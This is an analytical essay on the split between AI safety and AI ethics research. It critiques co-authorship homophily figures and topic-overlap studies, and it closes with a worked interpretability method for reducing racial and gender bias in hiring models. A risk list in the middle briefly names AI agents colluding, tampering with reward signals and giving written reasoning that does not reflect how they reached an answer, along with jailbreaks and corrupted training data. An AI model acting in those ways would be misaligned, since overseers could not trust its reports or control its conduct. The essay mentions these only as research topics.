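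The labels "near-term" and "long-term" may be part of the problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used them to describe four different things: how advanced an AI system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, unfair algorithms already in use might make inequality permanent. A survey with one chapter for present harms and another for future systems has no obvious place for research on that possibility.

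The two labels also lead people to misread each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. The two disagreed instead about whether the risk was important and tractable enough to work on already.

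A survey writer could describe each line of research on these four scales instead of assigning it to a camp. Doing so takes some judgement, as Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge, because people disagree about how certain or extreme a risk is. The scales also leave out disagreements about values. Two researchers could place a biased court program at the same point on all four and still disagree about whether its unfairness matters more than its accuracy.

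Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases where the deeper dispute looks hard to resolve and a practical decision is urgent. In one of their examples, two scientists can support the same rule requiring more caution about publishing research that others could misuse, one because criminals could exploit the results and the other because the open development of advanced AI seems dangerous in the long run.

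Stix and Maas expect governments to pay more attention to a community that agrees. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public debate between two leading figures in 2003 turned into a caricature of the field, with two successes. Biologists agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and scientists who opposed anti-missile systems helped prepare the way for the arms control treaty of 1972. These three cases were chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't establish that unity explains the different outcomes, and Stix and Maas claim only that division may have hurt the nanotechnologists.

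Stix and Maas also list the weaknesses of such agreements. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. It may also be too vague to commit anyone to anything, such as an agreement that developers should behave responsibly. They advise people to agree on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, and say explicitly that the communities need not merge.

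Negotiators can leave out their reasons for supporting a policy, but readers of a survey usually want to know them. A survey writer could still use the idea by describing a shared policy once and then giving each side's reasons for it.

### Four ways of dealing with the divide

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers deal with the tension:

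- *Radical confrontation* is an attempt to discredit the other side. Careful criticism can expose hidden assumptions, but personal attacks put off newcomers and crowd out people with mixed views.
- *Disengagement* is a refusal to discuss the disagreement, for example by saying that everyone should get on with the technical work. It keeps the peace but leaves caricatures in place, such as the idea that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness.
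- *Compartmentalized coexistence* is sharing conferences and committees while following separate agendas. One side handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. Each may also reinvent what the other already knows.
- *Critical bridging* is mapping the disagreements openly and working together where the two sides share a problem.

Surveys fall into similar groups. The shallow reviews don't mention fairness, so they are disengaged, though perhaps not on purpose. Qi and colleagues practise coexistence by acknowledging the "distinct communities" that work on fairness and leaving the subject to them. Hendrycks's textbook comes closer to bridging, because it uses ideas from its safety chapters to explain discrimination.

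Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging between the problems the two communities work on, rather than between the communities themselves or their worldviews. They choose problems partly because studying communities and worldviews would take sociological and anthropological research that they did not attempt. They also expect joint work on problems to bring the communities closer later, though a comparison of published papers can't test that.

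People can work on shared problems without settling their deeper differences. For example, if a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model's score will be misleading whether the benchmark measures bias or dangerous capabilities, so both communities need a way to detect the leak. They don't first have to agree on the chance of extinction or on whose interests should take priority. On the second question, *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes alignment research as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and ethics research as giving more weight to equality or to the people who are worst off.

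Bridging stops working when the two sides disagree about what the problem is. An engineer may see the errors of a police face recognition program as a fault to correct. According to Andrus and colleagues, fairness researchers are increasingly willing to consider that a technical fix is the wrong response. Work that the engineer sees as progress, such as building a more accurate classifier, would then be a step backwards to the fairness researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh set such conflicts aside and ask for a taxonomy of disagreements, which would show which ones need negotiation rather than bridging.

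If the two fields are linked, a survey writer would cover one in depth and mark the problems it shares with the other. For example, an entry on explaining a model's decisions would cite both literatures and describe how their aims differ. According to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Such an entry needs much less space than a chapter on fairness and is more useful than a sentence that only refers readers elsewhere.

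### A workshop and an association

Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a two-day meeting in November 2023 between safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The meeting was meant to start a conversation between the two groups. Two Stanford institutes organised it with a philosophy laboratory at the Australian National University.

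The account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, includes a good example of a shared problem. Developers fine-tune some models to follow a set of written rules. Participants asked how the public could stay involved with those rules, as citizens do with a constitution through lawsuits or civil disobedience. Safety researchers know how to train a model on such rules, and ethics researchers have thought more about who should write them. The account also notes that AI safety work often leaves out community advocacy groups, whose exact role remained an open question.

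Seth Lazar, one of the organisers, called the workshop proof that integration offers the best hope for setting goals such as safety. This is weak evidence because he was judging his own event. The case would be stronger if participants from the two sides had later written papers together.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a more permanent attempt to connect safety and ethics research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see it as a possible home for researchers with both kinds of training. Roytburg and Miller, who address their paper partly to its members, praise its mission but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Unless people regularly cross between the tracks, the association could end up with the coexistence that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn about.

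### The case for two separate fields

Roytburg and Miller call the divide a schism, a word the linguist Emily Bender rejected in her essay *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical* (2023). A schism splits a group that was once united, but these communities grew out of different disciplines. Given that history, a merger would create something new rather than restore an earlier unity.

Bristow and colleagues also report Bender's view that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else, which would explain why elites worry about extinction and overlook harms to minorities. They cite her essay as an example of the charge that the other side's concerns have no value. Someone who believes that has no reason to try to connect the two fields. But her remark about elites explains at most why some people worry about extinction, and people can have selfish reasons to worry about a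 real danger.

Gebru (2022), who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, argues in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the effective altruism movement now drives the AI research agenda and has created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. If she is right, ethics researchers who joined the AI safety field would be supporting a cause of the harms they study.

However, her title criticises a *brand* of AI safety, which leaves room for a better one. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. People can share the concept of justice but hold different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, a researcher could reject the effective altruists' conception of AI safety but keep the concept. Bristow and colleagues add that using "safety" only for extinction is misleading, since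 biased policing is a matter of safety to the people it affects.

*AI safety on whose terms?* also criticises the technical agenda, but it doesn't ask for separate fields. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as a call for more work on sociotechnical AI safety. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* also proposes extending the field this way. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their comparison because they thought the term's meaning in practice was unclear. A survey that uses the term as a chapter title should therefore define it.

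Some critics distrust the word "safety" even when it covers present harms. During the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that policy must address threats to individuals and vulnerable communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023) observes in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that many people applauded the speech, but that it still tied policymaking to "safe AI". One reason to share his caution is that "safe" describes a product, and some questions in AI ethics are about whether anyone should use the product at all.

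Policy documents have used "safety" in a broader sense before. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) describes how the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) treated safety as preventing unintended harm, including discrimination and bias, through independent audits and limits on the use of data. Ethics researchers who stop using the word would also lose a claim to rules that use it in this broader sense.

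Safety researchers, for their part, have reasons to stay separate besides the fear that their field's name will lose its meaning. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers resent critics who dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" and don't engage with the argument that these models could become autonomous agents. Some safety researchers think that fixing only present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Either attitude could lead to unfair reviews. Reviewers who think loss of control is very unlikely may reject a paper on scheming because of its premise, and reviewers who think only about extinction may find a paper on biased hiring trivial. Separate venues give each paper reviewers who accept its premise and can concentrate on the quality of the work.

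The complaint about dilution also comes from outside research. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who thinks it absurd to use one term for both human extinction and the number of Muslim women in headscarves in generated pictures of car mechanics. The contrast is so large because he chose a minor example of bias, and it would be much smaller with the Dutch benefits scandal. A single field can also cover problems of very different severity, as medicine does with colds and cancer.

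If the fields should stay separate, a survey writer should choose a narrow title, name the other field and recommend a good overview of it. Some ethics researchers do not want the safety label. A broader survey can still include their papers based on their topics, but it should not describe the writers as safety researchers.

### The charge that ethics is too vague

Roytburg and Miller describe an objection to AI ethics that they call the scoping argument. Engineers say they can't build "justice" or "inclusivity" into a model because calls for them don't specify what to change in its design or training. If that were true of the whole field, a survey of technical methods would have little to include from it.

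Ethics research offers engineers plenty to try. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the remedies in ethics papers into 79 kinds and those in safety papers into 70. The ethics remedies include fairness metrics, algorithmic audits, collecting less personal data, and making a trained model forget some of what it learned. The totals depend on how finely the two researchers divided the remedies and aren't evidence that any of them work.

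Other recommendations are specific but are not meant for engineers. For example, a legislature could act on a proposal to ban police face recognition, and a welfare office could act on a proposal for an appeals process. Neither proposal belongs in a chapter on training methods, but a survey that includes governance could describe both.

Safety researchers also have vague goals. Bristow and colleagues point out that "alignment" could mean that a system follows people's goals, their interests, or the preferences they express or reveal through their behaviour, and these can conflict. Safety researchers have still made progress by choosing one meaning and working on it. Fairness researchers do the same when they choose a measure, and people still have to debate whether it was the right one.

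The objection is stronger against codes of ethics. Stix and Maas cite critics who find such codes hard to put into practice and think they give only an appearance of agreement. A survey writer could reasonably leave out most of these codes and still cover the research.

### The charge of borrowed legitimacy

A merger might also let one side take advantage of the other's good reputation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe people who use the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. Each side suspects the other of this. A company could mention bias in its safety report and do nothing about it. Solana thinks people "obsessed" with diversity benefit from the confusion of terms.

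Bristow and colleagues explain why ethics researchers worry about companies in particular. Talk of existential risk makes a company's product sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. It also lets the company call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules about privacy or pay that would apply now. Some ethics researchers would be willing to cooperate if alignment researchers acknowledged that companies get these benefits whether or not the risk is real. That seems a modest request, since a true warning can also benefit the company that gives it.

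Keeping the fields apart would not stop the borrowing. Most large developers' safety frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm, yet those companies already use the word "safety" freely. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh associate rhetorical cover with coexistence, where the two sides share a platform but don't examine each other's work. Closer contact should make empty gestures easier to spot, because a fairness researcher who reviews a safety paper can tell whether its paragraph on bias affects the method.

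This defence of closer contact assumes that the reviewer is free to object. In a merged field, her funding or next job might depend on the people she needs to criticise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh admit they may have underestimated the value of confrontation when compromise would let a company look ethical or safe without becoming so. Two linked fields have an advantage over a single field here because critics keep their own conferences and can publish there when cooperation fails.

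Survey writers can also gain undeserved legitimacy by adding a short chapter on bias to make a narrow survey look comprehensive. A reader can check for this by seeing whether the chapter on alignment training mentions the evidence that such training can harm speakers of African American English.

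## How far apart the two literatures are

The proposals for merging or linking AI safety and AI ethics assume a gap between them, and two studies have tried to measure it. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and found two groups that mostly co-author within their own group. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared what the papers are about, and found considerable overlap. Both can be right, but each result depends heavily on how the researchers sorted papers into safety and ethics.

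### How Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, safety or security. They narrowed these to 11,831 papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

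Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but they also let in many unrelated ones, so the researchers added the language model. The catch rates are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 91 percent of them and the other with 94 percent.

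For the network analysis, Roytburg and Miller used the keywords again to classify papers as "pure" safety (only safety keywords), "pure" ethics (only ethics keywords) or mixed (both). They classified each author by the same rule, using all of that author's papers, so a single paper with a keyword from the other list made an author mixed. They then dropped authors with only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

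| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Half of the regular authors are therefore mixed, which is surprising in a field that Roytburg and Miller call "deeply insular". Some of them may count as mixed only because the safety list includes the words "testing" and "validation". A fairness researcher who once described the validation of a hiring model could be classified as mixed instead of pure.

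### Homophily among eight researchers

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Imagine four safety researchers and four ethics researchers, with a link between any two who have written a paper together. Each group has four links among its own members, and two more links connect the groups. Eight of the ten links are within a group, so homophily is 80 percent. If the researchers had chosen their co-authors at random, it would have been about 43 percent, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs are within a group.

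Ed is hard to classify, since two of his four co-authors work on safety and two on ethics. The result depends on what the person counting does with him:

| How Ed counts | All links | Links involving safety researchers | Links involving ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ethics researcher | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| As a safety researcher | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
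| As a group of his own | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Left out | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

One ambiguous person out of eight can move the overall figure anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. In Roytburg and Miller's network, about half the authors are ambiguous.

### What the 83.1 percent means

Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both group figures, as in the first two rows of the table above, because a link between the groups counts only once in the overall figure but lowers both group figures.

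Roytburg and Miller give no numbers of links, but their percentages fix the proportions. For every 100 links between the groups, there must be about 277 between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors:

- Safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5 percent
- Ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2 percent
- Overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1 percent

Of all collaborations, 83.1 percent stay within a group, but over a quarter of the safety authors' collaborations and nearly a third of the ethics authors' are with the other group. People can therefore stress the divide or play it down by choosing which figure to quote. Random pairing with the same proportions would keep about half of all collaborations within a group, so 83.1 percent is well above chance.

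Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, by a rule they don't state. They can't have treated mixed authors as a third group, because the sums only work if every link falls into one of the three kinds. They can't have left mixed authors out either, because every link between safety and ethics must involve one. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics, but that can't be true of all these collaborations if half the network is mixed.

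Labelling authors by their papers also builds in some homophily, because each paper counts towards the labels of everyone who wrote it. Suppose there were no divide, and every researcher had written two papers and chosen the topic of each by tossing a coin. If two researchers share one safety paper, each is equally likely to be pure safety or mixed, and neither can be pure ethics. If mixed authors are then assigned to either group at random, 62.5 percent of such pairs end up in the same group.

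Roytburg and Miller test their result by shuffling the labels among the authors, which would give only 50 percent in this example. Shuffling the papers' labels and then working out the authors' labels again would be a fairer test. The real figure is high enough that a divide probably exists, but their test exaggerates how far that figure is from chance.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers linked by shared authors. Homophily is lower in this network, at 71.2 percent overall and 46.5 percent for safety papers, so more than half of the links from safety papers lead to ethics papers. They attribute this to a small number of authors who publish in both fields.

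### Distances and go-betweens

Another way to measure a divide is to count the steps between two authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana is two steps from Chloe. Roytburg and Miller calculated what share of author pairs can reach each other within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
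| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise the five-step result: 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. But two ethics authors are even less likely to be that close, so part of the distance seems to come from ethics researchers having fewer connections of any kind. The divide is clearest at three steps, where mixed pairs are the least likely to be connected. At seven steps, mixed pairs no longer differ statistically significantly from the average for same-group pairs.

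The 21.5 percent is also hard to account for. Shuffling labels doesn't change any links, so a safety-ethics pair in the shuffled network should be about as well connected as the average pair. If the network has safety and ethics authors in the same ratio as the pure authors, the five-step figures average about 18.6 percent. The 21.5 percent may be higher because the shuffle gave labels to mixed authors, who tend to publish more and so probably have more co-authors. Measured against 18.6 percent, the shortfall would be less than two points instead of nearly five.

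Roytburg and Miller's other main claim is that contact between the fields depends on very few people. They found that 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors pass through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, and 88.1 percent pass through the top 5 percent. But when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figures are still 52.9 and 86.4 percent. Most short routes in this network pass through a few prolific people with many co-authors, whichever two groups the routes connect, and only 1.7 points of the 88.1 percent are specific to safety and ethics.

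Roytburg and Miller call these connections extremely fragile because the top 1 percent's share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. It also falls to zero with shuffled labels. The top 1 percent is only about 46 people, so removing 100 probably removes nearly all of them. Removing 200 authors lowers the top 5 percent's share by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rearranged links. The drop is smallest in the real network, although Roytburg and Miller write that this network falls apart much faster than the random ones.

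In the abstract of their July 2026 version, Roytburg and Miller still attribute more than 85 percent of the bridging connections to 5 percent of *papers*, but their results are about authors.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts rather than co-authorship. Their corpus has 3,550 papers, collected up to 9 July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research.

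The researchers listed 60 risks for the ethics papers and 56 for the safety papers. One of them read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks, once using only the list for the paper's own field and once using both lists. A risk counts as shared if it often turned up in papers from the other field.

Nearly half of the ethics papers, 843 in all, are about bias in automated decisions. The safety papers are spread more evenly across risks. The most common risk is poor modelling choices, with 282 papers, followed by the dangers of robots and other physical systems, with 154. Another 120 papers deal with instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which would help a system achieve almost any aim. There are 37 on systems that improve themselves and 21 on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

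Some risks appear almost entirely in one of the two literatures. Ethics papers cover the unequal effects of environmental damage, the collection of data without consent, and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. Safety papers cover outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal, agents that collude with one another, and language models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

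Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also identify seven kinds of risk that both fields study, though usually with different concerns:

| Shared risk | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Explanations that are missing or that people can't act on | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
| Badly specified systems | Misunderstandings between people and systems; bias that emerges in use | Requirements that don't match how the system works |
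| Unreliable benchmarks and results | Whether outcomes are fair | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
| Undisclosed training data | Where the data came from; copyright; abusive content | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Data that changes after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of accuracy |
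| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and corrupted training data |

These categories are so broad that they exaggerate the overlap. A bank customer who wants to know why she was refused a loan and an engineer who wants to know which part of a network stores a fact both need an explanation, but the same explanation is unlikely to help both. The two literatures overlap more in their work on changing data. When a hospital moves a model to a new city, the model's error rate may rise for everyone or only for some groups, and the same test data would reveal either problem. The methods also overlap, since 78 of the ethics papers use techniques for looking inside models.

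Both corpora have gaps that affect the comparison. According to Silva and Oduro, about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at general conferences, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't search. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, are about privacy, whereas FAccT and AIES publish more on governance, participation and accountability. Leaving out the general conferences probably makes ethics look less technical than it is, and therefore further from safety.

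On the safety side, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose the laboratories from earlier surveys and acknowledge that this may have biased the selection. They also do not report having a second reader check the annotations, which matters most for the borderline papers that create the overlap.

### Whether the texts are converging

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two sets of texts are. They used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, a score between −1 and 1, and averaged it over every pairing of a safety paper with an ethics paper from the same year. The average has been rising, mainly because the safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper.

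The most obvious explanation is that safety researchers are taking up ethical concerns. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that researchers' use of AI writing tools may also be making everyone's prose more alike. A change in the mix of sources could also have contributed. The search behind the 383 older papers ended in November 2023, so every later safety paper comes from the chosen laboratories and researchers. If they write more like ethics researchers than engineers do, the average would move even if nobody had changed their mind. Repeating the measurement on the laboratories' papers alone would test this.

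Silva and Oduro provide some evidence that safety research has not moved closer to the concerns of ethics research. They recorded whether each abstract mentions harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Among safety papers, 10.6 percent did in 2020–22 and 11.3 percent in 2023–25, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics papers over the whole period. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them, usually language models. Ethics researchers study language models too, so the two literatures could sound more alike without sharing any more concerns.

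The gap between 11 and 78 percent depends partly on what Silva and Oduro counted as mentioning harm to people. They didn't count abstracts that mention only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general, so a paper on stopping a model from helping to start a pandemic could count as not mentioning harm to people. The lack of change over time is more reliable, because they applied the same rule in both periods.

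### Shared subjects and separate authors

Two groups can study the same problem without writing papers together, because people choose co-authors partly because they share a laboratory, supervisor, grant or method. Roytburg and Miller attribute the separation to different conferences, funding and university departments. Separate conferences can't be the main reason, because by their count more than three-quarters of the papers came from general machine learning and language conferences.

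Differences in method may matter more. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6 percent of safety papers analyse the inside of a model, compared with 2.2 percent of ethics papers. About 10 percent of ethics papers include a study of people, but only about 1 percent of safety papers do. A researcher who interviews rejected job applicants and one who traces circuits in a neural network may both be studying unexplained decisions, but neither has an obvious role in the other's project.

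Neither study shows whether the two groups read each other, which is what a survey writer would most like to know. Roytburg and Miller chose not to use citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, and they accept that their results don't rule out an exchange of ideas. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared only the texts. If safety papers on explanation regularly cite FAccT papers on explanation, knowledge already passes between the fields and a survey can concentrate on one of them. If they don't, a survey that covers both would tell its readers things they are unlikely to come across elsewhere.

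### What each sorting rule assumes

Measuring how far apart the safety and ethics literatures are requires first deciding which papers belong to each. A hypothetical paper that tests whether a chatbot's safety filters wrongly block messages in African American English, and calls the result racial bias, could be counted in either.

How a paper on racial bias in safety filters is classified depends on whose rule is used. Roytburg and Miller would call it mixed, because "safety filters" is on one of their lists and "racial bias" is on the other. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would count it as ethics if it appeared at FAccT. If it came from Anthropic, they would have to judge whether its focus was safety, and if a university team presented it at a language conference, it would probably be in neither of their corpora. Silva and Oduro would count it as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety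 problem of advanced models.

The rule used to classify papers makes a large difference. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection and compared the labels, which is the closest anyone has come to a replication. The labels matched for 81.1 percent of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics, but for only 27.3 percent of the 1,882 they had classified as safety. Silva and Oduro had put 31.0 percent of those safety papers under reliability and explanation, 32.1 percent under general machine learning, and 9.6 percent under ethics.

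Most of the "safety" authors in that network seem to work on robustness and similar topics, so the 83.1 percent figure is weak evidence about the quarrel between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about discrimination. Researchers on catastrophic risk could be closer to ethics than the figure suggests, or further from it, and Silva and Oduro didn't recalculate the network with their narrower labels.

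Their own rule also partly determines the result. It classifies most research on social bias in language models as ethics, so they admit that their finding that race research counts as ethics is "partly true by construction". They therefore also looked at evidence that doesn't depend on the label, such as where the papers appeared and whether the abstracts describe racial harm in safety or ethics vocabulary.

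Under the all-harms definition, fairness papers are safety papers, and all three studies describe an ordinary division within one field. Astronomers who study planets seldom write papers with those who study distant galaxies, but both groups are doing astronomy. A survey writer can't use a high homophily figure to justify leaving fairness out, or use the seven shared risks to show that it belongs.

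Bristow and colleagues object to the two-way split between ethics and safety because they consider it an inaccurate model of how people think about AI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used the split to keep their data manageable. Roytburg and Miller already have the data to avoid it, since they scored every author from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety). A chart of those scores would show whether the mixed authors cluster near the two ends or spread across the middle.

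## Whether present harms and catastrophic risks share causes and remedies

Suppose a bank uses a program to check customers' identities from photographs. The program is right for 95 percent of one group, which makes up 90 percent of customers, and for 50 percent of everyone else. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5 percent. The bank then expands into a country where the two groups are the same size, and the same program's accuracy there is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50 = 72.5 percent.

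A fairness researcher would have objected before the expansion, because the program failed one group ten times as often as the other. An engineer watching the average failure rate might have noticed the same defect only afterwards, and would then have called it distributional shift, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists as a research problem. A survey that covers distributional shift but not fairness leaves out the people most likely to find this defect early.

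### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training raises average accuracy. Among the bank's original customers, a one-point gain in accuracy adds 0.9 points to the average if it goes to the larger group but only 0.1 if it goes to the smaller. Training therefore favors a one-point gain for the larger group even if it lowers accuracy for the smaller group by up to nine points.

Developers can instead train for the worst-off group. They repeatedly check which group has the highest error and adjust the program to reduce it, even if the average suffers. Suppose the resulting program is right for 85 percent of both groups:

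| Smaller group's share of customers | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 85% |
| 22% | 85.1% | 85% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 85% |
| 90% | 54.5% | 85% |

Average accuracy lies between the two groups' accuracies, so it can't fall below the accuracy for the worst-off group, whatever the mix of customers. Raising the worst-off group's accuracy makes the program fairer and also protects it against a change in the mix. Doing so lowers accuracy among the bank's original customers by 5.5 points, but raises average accuracy once the smaller group exceeds about 22 percent of customers.

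Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, suggest tracking results for the worst-off group alongside the average. They also report that methods that help models cope with unfamiliar conditions can improve fairness. But most fairness methods fail when the data changes, for example when a hospital uses a different brand of scanner from the one that produced the training images. The guarantee in the table doesn't cover that case, because the new scanner could lower accuracy within each group. Many methods designed for such changes do little better than ordinary training on varied data.

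Neither fairness nor robustness guarantees the other. A program that is right for 60 percent of each group is fair if fairness is measured by equal accuracy, but it is still unreliable. A lending program that follows an instruction to discriminate can be unfair without making a technical error.

### Critch's ratings

The bank example links fairness to reliability, which matters to a survey of catastrophic risk only if reliability helps to prevent catastrophe. Critch (2020), who works on existential risk, doubted that it does. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he scored ten areas out of 10, calling the scores "entirely subjective":

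| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 |
| Training several agents together | 2 | 4 |
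| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 3 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 |

Critch scores robustness low partly because companies need it to sell products and will work on it anyway. He gives a similar reason for his low score for preference learning, a central topic in alignment, and adds that progress on alignment speeds up the release of powerful systems, which leaves less time to agree on treaties.

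Critch bases his case for fairness research on what he calls governance demands, meaning public pressure on AI, such as pressure for it to be fair or not to cause human extinction. A company can resist such a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it. Researchers who publish a working method weaken that excuse. He thinks fairness research makes AI governance as a whole more legitimate by answering an existing demand, and that this legitimacy would help with later demands about extinction.

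On this argument, the two kinds of harm share a political remedy more than a technical one. The argument depends on researchers being able to show that fairness is achievable, but companies can cite the dispute over COMPAS and reply that a program usually can't satisfy every common measure of fairness at once. Regulators may also learn little from rules for auditing hiring software about how to supervise a system that resists them. Critch notes that most fairness research was not done with existential safety in mind, and hopes that more people who care about extinction will study fairness.

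### An interpretability method applied to hiring

Interpretability research, which shares the top score in Critch's table, has since produced a remedy for bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models that decide whom to invite for a job interview. The study used real résumés from people in information technology, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

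In a simple test, the instructions nearly eliminated the gaps between groups. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an order to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men in every model that became biased. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

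The remedy works on the lists of numbers with which a model represents text internally:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that vary the person's race, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, *u*, along which the model's representation of race varies.
3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along that direction.
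4. When the model reads a résumé, move its internal state, *v*, to the midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

If white candidates average 3 along this direction and Black candidates average −1, every résumé now gets 1, and the rest of the representation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

Editing the four open models reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. The edit also worked when a résumé suggested race only through the alumni network of a historically Black college, although the invented scenarios contained no such clue. On a general knowledge test, three models lost about 1 point or less and the fourth lost 3.7.

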